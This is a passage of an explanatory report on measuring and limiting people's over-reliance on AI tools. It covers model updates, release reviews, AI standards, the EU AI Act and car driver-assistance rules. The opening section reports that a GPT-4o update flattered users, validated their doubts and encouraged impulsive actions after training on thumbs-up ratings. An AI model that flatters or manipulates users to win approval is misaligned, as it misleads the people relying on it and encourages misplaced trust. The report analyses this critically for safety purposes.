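An update can also make a model more likely to encourage misplaced trust. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The version OpenAI rolled out on 24–25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

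The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed them separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before OpenAI launched the new version, automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. None of the release tests specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI's ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch.

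The user trial was poor evidence because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If training teaches a model to win approval, a test that measures approval is unlikely to reveal the problem.

OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days of exposure could affect many of them.

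OpenAI then changed its release review so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. The company also added tests for flattery and planned an optional early-access phase for some releases. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to explain future updates, including their known limitations.

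These changes are sensible, but OpenAI didn't say how much flattery would block a release. Its later tests, including those for GPT-5.6, compare versions more systematically but score only the model's replies.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option.

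*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Some of the first group had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their working methods around them. This knowledge, like what the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study learned about Marvin, lost much of its value in a day. For the second group the loss was personal, and one user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

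Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% compared with 15%). Lai presents this as an association and can't show that forcing the change on users caused the protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

In September, after OpenAI had restored the model, the company's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. There may be good safety reasons for this, but people can't learn where a model fails if they don't know which model is answering.

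OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had improved the personality of newer models in response to feedback, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of 100 million users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people, and those who had kept choosing the old model were probably among the most attached. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that some began building their own versions.

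In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative.

The protest isn't evidence that GPT-4o deserved all this trust. OpenAI had said that one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was a lower level of unhealthy emotional reliance. If that was right, some of the people most upset by the change were those it was supposed to protect. Their distress was still a foreseeable result of how OpenAI made the change. People who used the model for work had a simpler complaint, which earlier notice could have addressed.

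Users also called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that nobody had tested such claims before, and concludes that something other than empathy changed. A company about to retire a popular model could compare it with its replacement first, to learn which complaints to expect and which to fix.

### Comparing the versions

Before an update, a team should compare which cases the old and new versions get wrong, as well as how many. This can cost less than it sounds because reviewers need to read only the cases where the versions disagree. The contract assistant gives each clause one of two labels, so when the versions disagree, exactly one is wrong. If the company runs both on 3,000 past liability clauses, they will disagree on about 150 at the rates in the example. Lawyers who read those 150 would find about 60 new errors and 90 corrected ones. If two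 lawyers judge each clause independently at $20 a reading, the comparison would cost about $6,000.

Sorting the new errors by type is the most useful part. If nearly all 60 involve terms defined elsewhere in the contract, the company can fix that weakness or have the software send such clauses for a full check. If the comparison finds no new errors in 3,000 clauses, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of new errors is below one in 1,000.

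Some disagreements may be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on another day. Running the old version twice shows how many occur without an update. The method also works less well for drafted text, where almost every output changes a little. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest also tracking cases where one wrong answer replaces another, since users may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake.

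The team then needs to repeat the reliance test with people who know the old version. New recruits have no old habits, so they could pass a test that existing users would fail. If 19 experienced lawyers each see one of the new errors among ordinary labels and all of them reject it, the company can be 95% confident that lawyers accept fewer than 15% of such errors. In the example, that is just enough to stay within the limit of 4 undetected errors per 1,000.

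Few companies will do this for every minor change, but they can decide in advance which changes need the full procedure, much as makers of some medical devices agree certain changes with a regulator beforehand. The full procedure should cover new retrievers and new standing instructions. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix changed only the instructions, and OpenAI expected it to alter the model's behaviour for everyone.

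### Telling users what changed

People tend to assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to correct this assumption, using a simple game in which an AI agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves over five rounds, and after each round it switched to a new strategy that could be better or worse. One group only received a notice of the update. The other groups watched the old and new versions play side by side, either on the same board as before, on a random board or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

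The last method was the best at helping people tell whether an update had improved the agent, especially when the agent had become worse. All the groups that saw demonstrations had already heard that updates could do harm, so this general warning was evidently less useful than a well-chosen example.

The game is a long way from contract law, but the principle is easy to apply. A notice that says "improved accuracy" would encourage lawyers to check less just when they need to check in new places. The company could write this instead:

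> The assistant now makes fewer mistakes on clauses with unusual wording. It sometimes accepts a liability cap that depends on a definition elsewhere in the contract. Checking the definition before you accept the label can catch this mistake.

Below the notice, the software could show two or three real clauses that the old version labeled correctly and the new one doesn't. Without such information, users have to discover the changes by making mistakes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem "update opacity" and argues that it slows the return to earlier performance. The problem is worst for people who knew the old version well and were confident in it.

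In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied what happens when an update changes the explanations people see. According to Solomon and colleagues, such changes affect how accurate and consistent people think the model is. An update could therefore shift trust by changing the explanations, even if the labels stayed the same.

### Staged release and a way back

A notice may not work, so the company should release the update to a small group first and watch what they do. Suppose ten lawyers get the new version, and in the first month the company seeds two errors into each lawyer's work, matching the mix of errors that the new version makes. The lawyers will accept about two of the 20 errors if *o* is still 10%, and about 14 if it has jumped to 70%. An alarm set at six accepted errors would almost never miss a jump that large, and it would go off by mistake about 1% of the time. Detecting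 a smaller rise, from 10% to 20%, would need a larger group or a longer trial.

The GPT-4o case shows that the usefulness of a staged release depends on what the company measures during it. OpenAI tried the update on a small group, but it relied mainly on ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

The company also needs to be able to restore the old version, and to decide beforehand when it would do so. If it rents the model, its ability to restore the old version depends on the vendor. OpenAI offers fixed, dated versions of some models through its API, but Wu points out that it never released a dated copy of the last GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Business and education customers can turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A company whose reliance tests take two months should check that the old version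 will be available for longer than that.

Returning to an older model is also an update, and it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution* used language models to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements wrong, and moving back made 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements wrong. If lawyers have used a new version for three months, they will have started to learn its weaknesses, so the company should warn them again about the old version's weaknesses. A quick return, such as OpenAI's, largely avoids this problem.

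### Restoring trust after a failure

Users may distrust a product for some time after a serious failure, even if the company has fixed the problem. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes an experiment in which people bet on whether an AI's answers were right, guided by its stated confidence. After a run of confident but wrong answers, they placed smaller bets. They gradually got better again at judging which answers were right but kept betting less, so they earned less than they could have.

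Much of the research on repairing trust comes from robotics. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when it failed, then rose to 65.6 after it apologised with a sad face, a recovery of 44% of the lost trust. After a failure in a second task, an apology recovered 38% of the loss.

An apology combined with an explanation of the failure is among the most effective responses, according to research that *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises. But if a robot promises to do better and then fails again, trust falls further than if it had not responded at all. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. The evidence is mixed overall, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with repeated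 failures in which none of the usual responses fully restored trust.

Chatbots may need different treatment. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but they disagreed about what a chatbot should say after inventing a fact. Preferring an apology also doesn't mean that people will rely on the product more appropriately after receiving it.

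*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared an apology, a denial, a promise and an announcement that the model had been updated. Denial was the least effective at repairing trust. The responses changed people's trust even though the AI was equally accurate in every case. Trust repair is therefore useful after a real fix but dangerous without one, because a company that apologises well for a fault it hasn't corrected encourages people to accept the next wrong answer.

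Restoring trust would also be wrong if people trusted the product too much before it failed. Suppose the new contract assistant misses several liability caps, the company goes back to the old version, and the lawyers start to check every label. They should have been checking the liability labels all along, so the company should not discourage that. Checking the administrative labels isn't worth the lawyers' time, so the company has good reason to show them that those labels are as reliable as before.

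It can test its message on half of the lawyers before sending it to everyone. The message works if the lawyers who receive it stop checking administrative labels but still catch as many seeded errors in liability clauses as the lawyers who don't receive it.

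## Reliance requirements in company processes, standards and AI law

Companies that build software carefully already analyse hazards, list requirements, plan tests, review releases, handle incidents and reassess products periodically. A reliance requirement can go through the same steps. This makes it more likely to affect decisions than putting it in a separate "trust" programme, because a release manager has to deal with a failed requirement but may never read a report about trust.

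### Where reliance enters the process

A hazard analysis lists the ways a product can cause harm. For the contract assistant, engineers would naturally list wrong labels. They should also list how lawyers respond to labels, because a wrong label causes harm only if someone accepts it, and rejecting a correct label makes it useless.

*ELATE v1.2* (2024) is a good list of questions from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The questions include how users might come to have too much or too little confidence in the outputs, and how people might fail to intervene. Next to each question, the team records how it will know that it has dealt with the problem, and by when.

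MITRE's examples include hazards that an engineer could easily miss. In one, developers removed the raw data from a display when they added AI. Users protested because they had used the raw data to notice what the AI missed, and the developers put it back. In another, people gained trust in a poorly performing system because its results were imperfect in a consistent way.

The limits on *o* and *u* then go into the same list of requirements as accuracy and speed. The test plan has to follow soon after, because finding 50 lawyers for the test takes longer than booking a server. At the release review, reviewers compare the test results with limits the company set before anyone had seen those results.

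When a bad clause comes to light, the company's incident process should also establish what label the assistant gave it, whether the lawyer changed the label and how long the lawyer spent on the clause. An incident form that offers only a choice between "model error" and "user error" is little help, because both occur when a lawyer accepts a wrong label.

In a periodic review, the company checks whether its original assumptions still hold. If the average loss from a bad liability clause has doubled to $4,000, the company should reconsider its limits even if the software hasn't changed.

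A traceability table connects each hazard to the requirement, design measure, test and monitoring that deal with it. Each hazard normally has its own row. This is a single row for the contract assistant, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Hazard** | A lawyer accepts a wrong "acceptable" label, and the company signs a contract with unlimited liability |
| **Likely cause** | The lawyer sees the label first and skips the check |
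| **Requirement** | At normal volume, contract lawyers accept no more than 10% of wrong liability labels, reject no more than 5% of right ones and spend no more than ten minutes on a typical clause |
| **Design measure** | The software hides the label until the lawyer has recorded a judgement |
| **Test** | 51 lawyers from the company and its outside law firms each see ten seeded errors among ordinary labels |
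| **Release criterion** | Lawyers accept no more than 31 of the 510 wrong labels, and the test shows with 95% confidence that *u* is below 5% |
| **Monitoring** | About 100 seeded errors a month, with an alarm if lawyers accept 11 or more |
| **Repeat the test** | After any significant change to the model, the retriever or the standing instructions |
| **Owner** | Head of contract operations |

The figure of 31 comes from the same calculation as the triage test. If ρ is 0.2, the 510 decisions carry about as much information as 182 independent ones, and 31 acceptances are few enough for 95% confidence that *o* is below 10%.

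Filling in the row also shows that the requirement and its test conflict. With the current check, the lawyers can't get *o* below 10%, so they would fail the test about 95% of the time. The company must either relax the limit or find a check that misses only about one wrong label in twenty, which would give lawyers who always check about an 80% chance of passing. If the requirement and the test plan were in separate documents, the company might not notice the conflict until it had paid for the test.

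### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) turned many of these steps into duties for the company's own product teams. Goal A5, on human oversight, applied to all of its AI systems. Goal T1, on whether people can understand a system's behaviour, applied to systems whose outputs inform decisions by or about people. The contract assistant would have fallen under both. Together, the goals set out five steps:

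1. **Name the overseers.** Under A5, the team identifies the people who will troubleshoot, operate, oversee and control the system. T1 adds the people who make decisions with its outputs and those whom the decisions affect. For the contract assistant, these would include the lawyers, the staff who can switch it off and the suppliers.
2. **Design against automation bias.** The team identifies which parts of the interface, alerts and training materials will help overseers interpret the system, override it when necessary and stay aware of automation bias. T1 also requires a record of how the design discourages that bias. If another company builds the interface, the team gives that company guidance.
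3. **Set metrics and release criteria.** A5 requires a way to evaluate whether people can carry out each oversight task "in realistic conditions of system use". T1 requires one for whether they can interpret the outputs "reasonably well".
4. **Test before release.** A5 specifies a near-release version. T1 specifies only a test before release, but the team must also decide how often to repeat it afterwards. Microsoft recommends that user researchers design both evaluations.
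5. **Plan for missed criteria.** The team consults the reviewers named in its impact assessment and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. For sensitive uses, it also consults Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

Neither goal contains a numerical threshold. This is reasonable because the right limit depends on the harm, but it lets a team choose a limit of 60%, meet it and comply with the standard.

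The T1 test is also easier to pass than a reliance test. A lawyer may explain exactly what a label means and still accept it without reading the clause. The A5 test comes closer to testing reliance if the team counts the errors people catch, rather than only asking them whether they could catch one.

A team that misses a criterion under A5 or T1 must make a plan but doesn't necessarily have to delay. Goal A3, on whether a system is fit for its purpose, is stricter. If the evidence doesn't support an intended use, the team must either remove that use from customer-facing materials and tell current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. A company that borrows from the standard could apply the same consequences to a missed limit on *o*.

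Microsoft has since replaced this version. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on memory and agents in 2024 and 2025, then rebuilt the whole standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the new structure. One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform and application, while scenario requirements apply in particular cases, such as agents.

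One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, deals with emotional reliance, which A5 and T1 don't mention. It requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. A team that copies A5 and T1 is therefore copying an old version, although the five steps are still a sensible template. Microsoft's over-reliance framework gives more guidance on the second step.

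A large company can't run a full reliance test on everything it releases. According to the same report, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day. Testing each one with 50 participants would take about 125,000 participants a year. Such a company has to reserve the full test for those where misplaced reliance could do the most harm, and use simpler checks for the rest.

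### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST, the US standards institute, has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company can name an owner for the reliance requirement under "govern", identify over-reliance as a hazard under "map", estimate *o* and *u* under "measure", and decide on release and respond to alarms under "manage". NIST's guidance on "manage" suggests that organisations weigh a system's risks against its benefits and keep tracking both after deployment.

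The framework's generative AI profile, which NIST published in 2024, addresses the problem more directly. One of its 12 risks, "human-AI configuration", includes automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement, as well as unjustified aversion to algorithms, so it covers both too much trust and too little. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so the profile gives teams guidance to look for over-reliance but includes no limit on how much is acceptable.

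ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a policy, risk and impact assessments, objectives, monitoring, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The objectives should be measurable where practicable, so a company could adopt its limits on *o* and *u* as objectives and have the auditor check that it follows up on them.

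It could also get the certificate without setting any limit on reliance. Certification is evidence that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, but a customer who wants to know whether lawyers catch wrong labels still has to see the test results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The contract assistant is probably not high-risk, but the triage assistant may well be.

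The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and "remain aware" of automation bias. Providers must make this awareness possible, but the article sets no limit on how many errors overseers may miss.

Awareness doesn't guarantee good results. People in Bo and colleagues' experiment accepted 44% of wrong advice on logic questions, even with a disclaimer. A provider whose users behaved like this could argue, perhaps correctly, that it had enabled them to stay aware. It could also point out that the hospital decides how many letters each nurse must read. The Act deals with that partly through Article 26, which requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,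 training and authority.

Article 9 comes closer to requiring a measured result. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define in advance. A provider that has identified over-reliance as a risk would have good reason to include *o* among those metrics, but the Act doesn't mention *o* or set a value for it. It is open to interpretation whether Article 9 requires providers to measure reliance at all.

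The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed several dates:

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | Providers and users of any AI system at work support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; new wording from 27 July 2026 |
| **9 and 14** | Providers of high-risk systems manage and test risks, and design for human oversight | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
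| **72** | Providers of high-risk systems monitor them after release under a written plan | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment to Article 4 moved the law further from requiring measured results. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This article does apply to the company with the contract assistant, and a short course for its lawyers might satisfy it even if they caught no more errors than before.

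Article 72 comes closest in the Act to requiring providers to keep measuring. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and their plan for doing so is part of the technical documentation. The European Union (2024) originally instructed the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. Under the amendment, the Commission will instead issue guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that providers must still maintain a monitoring system and a plan.

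It is debatable how much Article 72 requires a provider to do before December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the article itself, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records it as applicable to certain Annex I products since 2 August 2026. But the Union did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. A company in this position should get legal advice.

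Systems already on the market are also exempt until their design changes significantly, if the provider has sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the new rules apply. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A new underlying model could be a significant change, so an update in 2028 might make Article 14 apply to a previously exempt product. The company should check this before the update, when it compares the two versions' errors.

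None of these general rules sets a maximum over-reliance rate. Some rules for particular sectors go further in what they make manufacturers test.

### An assurance case and its weakest step

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product satisfies some claim. Safety engineers have long used such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. The release review for the contract assistant might consider this one, which assumes that the company has improved the check and run the test:

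The claim is that contract lawyers' reliance on the assistant's liability labels is acceptable, for four reasons. First, the limits are strict enough, because with an error rate of 4%, an *o* of 10% leaves undetected errors in 0.4% of clauses, and an audit found that lawyers working alone miss at least as many. Second, lawyers met the limits in the test, accepting 28 of 510 wrong labels and rejecting 3% of right ones. Third, they will behave at work as they did in the test, where they took about as long over each clause as they usually do. Fourth, the company will notice if this changes, because it seeds errors every month and has an alarm threshold, and it has practised returning to the old version.

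Step 3 is the weakest. Similar checking times are some evidence that the test was realistic, but lawyers who expect mistakes may use the same ten minutes more carefully. The test also contained more errors than real work does, which tends to keep people alert.

Suppose *o* was 5.5% in the test but is 16% at work. Undetected errors would then affect 0.64% of liability clauses and about one contract in 16, compared with one contract in 25 at the limit. Steps 1 and 2 would look the same, so a reviewer who read only the case would not know that the claim was false.

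The product manager would have only weak evidence for the claim if lawyers had used the assistant for three months and nobody had found a bad clause, because a bad liability clause may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. Even proof that few errors got through wouldn't establish the claim. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who follow an accurate system on every decision can perform well, but are merely complying with it. If the assistant's error rate happened to be 0.4%, lawyers who accepted every label unread would stay within the company's limit on undetected errors, even though *o* would be 100%. They would have no protection if the next update made the model worse.

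The company can strengthen step 3 by claiming less and approving the release for only five months. At two seeded errors per lawyer per month, live work would by then have included as many seeded errors as the test, and the company could replace the evidence on checking times with the result from live work. If the lawyers exceeded a limit, the approval would end.

The seeded errors copy mistakes that somebody has already found, so the test and the monitoring would still provide little evidence about kinds of mistake that nobody has seen. The case should explicitly list this as a weakness, and the audits of random clauses should continue because of it.

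### How teams work in practice

Published standards show what companies require of their teams, but there is much less evidence about what the teams do. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) reports interviews with 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and product managers at 14 organisations. It found that work on AI products rarely began with the needs of end users, partly because designers struggled to define an AI experience in advance. If that is still common, many teams choose a model before they know what its users will have to check, and write reliance requirements late, when changing the design is expensive.

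In *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design*, Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) studied how people would build appropriate trust into a design process. They ran three workshops with 13 graduate students in design and computer science, all of whom had worked on AI projects. The students planned an imaginary system to help doctors and patients manage diabetes. They mapped the people involved and every stage from the first idea to maintenance.

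The students approached appropriate trust in three ways: as a result of ethical development, as communication of how trustworthy the system is, and as something that grows through interaction. Under the first approach, many of their recommendations concerned data, such as collecting less of it and giving patients more control. These were meant to remove causes of under-trust and create opportunities to foster trust.

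These are good aims, but a system could respect everyone's privacy while doctors accepted most of its errors. The students also had reasons for increasing trust, although they had studied appropriate trust to prepare for the workshop. A team that discusses trust without a definition of *o* may also start aiming to increase it. The study suggests this problem, but with only 13 students from one university, it is weaker evidence of how common the problem is among working designers.

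*A Goal, Question, Metric Approach to Coherent Use Integration* (Rassmann, 2022), a master's thesis from the University of Maryland, defines "coherent use" as a state in which a system performs well and its users can tell when to trust it. In its approach, developers answer a set of questions at each stage of their work and choose metrics for the answers.

During planning, for example, they might count the requirements that make the system more transparent. Before release, they check whether features such as confidence scores work correctly. Once people are using the system, they count accidents caused by misuse and disuse and compare the total with those of earlier versions.

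This fits easily into normal software development but has gaps as a reliance requirement. The example metrics count misuse and disuse only after release, when mistakes can already hurt people. A confidence score can also pass the earlier check by being accurate, even if users ignore it. The last question, whether the current level of coherent use is sufficient, depends on the developer's judgement.

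Another problem is that Rassmann extends the definition of disuse to cases in which a user rightly distrusts a wrong output, on the grounds that the developers have spent money on something people don't use. A lawyer who catches a wrong label therefore adds to the failure count. A team that borrows these metrics should count such cases separately, as correct rejections.

Monitoring after release seems to get less attention than testing before it. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports on a 2026 summit in Glasgow that the non-profit Partnership on AI helped to organise. Firms that assess AI systems for other companies said that they do most of their work before deployment, and that clients request monitoring afterwards less than any other service. At a workshop there, 52% of attendees named low demand for assurance as one of the field's biggest gaps.

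This finding is about demand for outside monitoring, which companies need less if they monitor their own products. Microsoft, for example, has written incident response playbooks on 13 topics. Companies may therefore still be monitoring their products, but the low demand suggests that few pay an independent assessor to check what they find.

Pratt's explanations include unclear regulatory expectations and companies' reluctance to expose their systems. When the workshop asked how to increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, the most popular option. Assessors have a commercial interest in that answer, and people who attend a summit on AI standards are not typical of industry.

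A further obstacle is that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring are still at an early stage, according to the NIST report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). A company may therefore find no vendor that sells a standard measurement of *o* in the field.

### Who owns the requirement

The requirement needs one named owner who can delay a release. In the traceability table, this is the head of contract operations, who is accountable for bad clauses. The product manager would be a poor choice if her bonus depends on how much people use the assistant. User researchers can run the test, but they should be able to report a failure without the product manager's approval.

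Usage targets can conflict with the limits on *u* and *o*, and a company can calculate how. Lawyers who are exactly at both limits accept 91.6% of labels. To reach a target of 95%, the product manager can either help lawyers recognise right labels until *u* falls to about 1.5%, or let *o* rise to 95%.

Lawyers who accepted every right label and 10% of the wrong ones would have an acceptance rate of 96.4%. They could meet a higher target only by exceeding the limit on *o* or using a more accurate model. A company should calculate this maximum before it sets a usage target, and should count growth in acceptance as a success only while both limits are met.

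The organisation that uses the product can create the same conflict with a quota. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each liability clause can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If a manager demands 80, the lawyer has six minutes for each, and the test results no longer apply. The owner of the requirement should therefore have to approve changes to the workload as well as to the software.

In consumer products, the conflict is often about how much time users spend. Users may spend more time with a companion chatbot that is harder to leave, so a team with a target for daily minutes has an incentive to encourage emotional reliance. Microsoft's rules against human-like behaviour and emotional entanglement could reduce this kind of use of its products, and a product team is unlikely to accept that reduction unless senior managers also adjust its targets.

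The first person to notice a problem may work for a manager who can only meet a target by ignoring it. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. A smaller company could let its user researchers report a failed reliance test directly to the chair of the release review.

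## What regulators of cars and medical devices already require

Makers of cars and medical devices face more detailed rules on over-reliance than the EU AI Act contains. They must show how a design keeps users attentive or prevents dangerous mistakes, and report serious harm after release. The main rules in both sectors set no limit on *o* but use substitutes that are easier to check, such as how quickly a car warns a driver who looks away.

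### Driver assistance under UN Regulation No. 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that control a car's steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), 61 parties to the underlying UN agreement apply it. An authority approves each vehicle type after auditing the maker's documents and testing the vehicle on a track and public roads.

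The introduction explains that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less closely they supervise it over time. The system must therefore monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond no later than this:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| **5 seconds** | A visual request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
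| **8 seconds** | A stronger request, always with a sound or vibration |
| **13 seconds** | An instruction to take over control immediately |
| **18 seconds** | The car starts to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 170 metres before the first request and 600 metres before it begins to stop. The limits for taking both hands off the wheel are looser, with the first request after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

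Some of the requirements make the system harder to fool. Looking at the instrument panel doesn't count as watching the road, a glance back at the road must last at least a fifth of a second to count, and makers need a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. If a driver's inattention triggers the automatic stop more than once, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

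The regulation requires makers to avoid over-reliance by drivers, but it treats compliance with its information, monitoring and warning rules as proof that they have done so. It doesn't require anyone to measure how many hazards drivers miss. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring can't directly detect cognitive disengagement, so a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about work may get no warning.

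The regulation also bars makers from misleading customers about a system's capabilities, limits or level of automation in documents, videos and website materials for consumers. Makers must provide free information in non-technical language, although, according to the introduction, no rule can guarantee that drivers will read or understand it.

After approval, makers must notify the authority of any collision that sets off an airbag or causes an injury needing medical help, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. The five-second window covers crashes in which the driver switched the system off just before impact. The maker then investigates, and if the system was a likely cause, the maker must say what design changes it plans.

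Makers also report, at least once a year, how far people drove with the system active and how often it had to respond to an unavailable driver. An authority can use these figures to calculate responses per million kilometres. This rate measures inattention in actual use, but it misses drivers who look up at every warning and then look away again.

UNECE's members have kept expanding what the systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal that covers manoeuvres started by the system and driving without requests that the driver hold the wheel. Its *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that a further series of amendments followed that month.

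Before that vote, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This reply doesn't answer the question, because a driver's attention may change when the car starts manoeuvres itself. Norway welcomed stronger driver monitoring but worried that the extensions could bring these systems too close to automated driving.

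Under a separate proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), systems would not have to ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. The working party amended it and sent it for a vote in November 2026.

### How Euro NCAP weighs assistance against engagement

Euro NCAP, an independent European programme best known for its crash-test stars, publishes a separate grade for driver assistance. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points in each of three areas:

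- Vehicle Assistance (*V*) is how well the car controls its speed, distance and steering.
- Driver Engagement (*D*) is how well it informs drivers and keeps them involved.
- Safety Backup (*B*) is how it copes with blocked sensors, unresponsive drivers and imminent collisions.

Only the lower of the first two scores counts towards the total:

Total = min(*V*, *D*) + *B*.

A car needs 160 points for "Very Good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry". A car that scores 95 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for backup gets a total of 140, because its assistance score counts only up to its engagement score. Better steering would therefore not raise the total. A less capable car with 80 in all three areas gets 160 and is graded "Very Good". This result fits Lee and See's suggestion that a simpler system may be the better choice if its users know when to doubt it.

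Engagement has four parts worth 25 points each: consumer information, system status, driver monitoring and driving collaboration. Ten of the consumer information points depend on the system's name. A name that includes "assist" gets all ten and a neutral name gets five, while names that contain "auto" or "pilot" break the rule. The maker loses another five points, for marketing, if the assessors find one advertisement that exaggerates what the system does.

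Cars earn the monitoring points by detecting long distraction, repeated short glances away and phone use. They earn a bonus if they lock the driver out of assisted mode for the rest of the journey after three distractions within half an hour. Driving collaboration covers what happens when the driver steers, for example around a pothole. A car gets most of these points if the driver can override the steering without much force and the assistance resumes afterwards. Drivers may hesitate to step in if the steering resists them or the assistance switches off each time.

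Good scores for information and status can make up for bad monitoring, so a car with no monitoring points could still get 75 for engagement. Euro NCAP partly corrects this weakness in its star rating, which gives a car points for driver monitoring only if its assistance system gets at least half marks for both monitoring and collaboration.

The grade also depends on how the car responds to a distracted driver. The carmaker submits a dossier with a predicted score, and a laboratory spot-checks it. The protocol doesn't require tests of whether the warnings make ordinary drivers notice more hazards.

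### The Tesla Autopilot case

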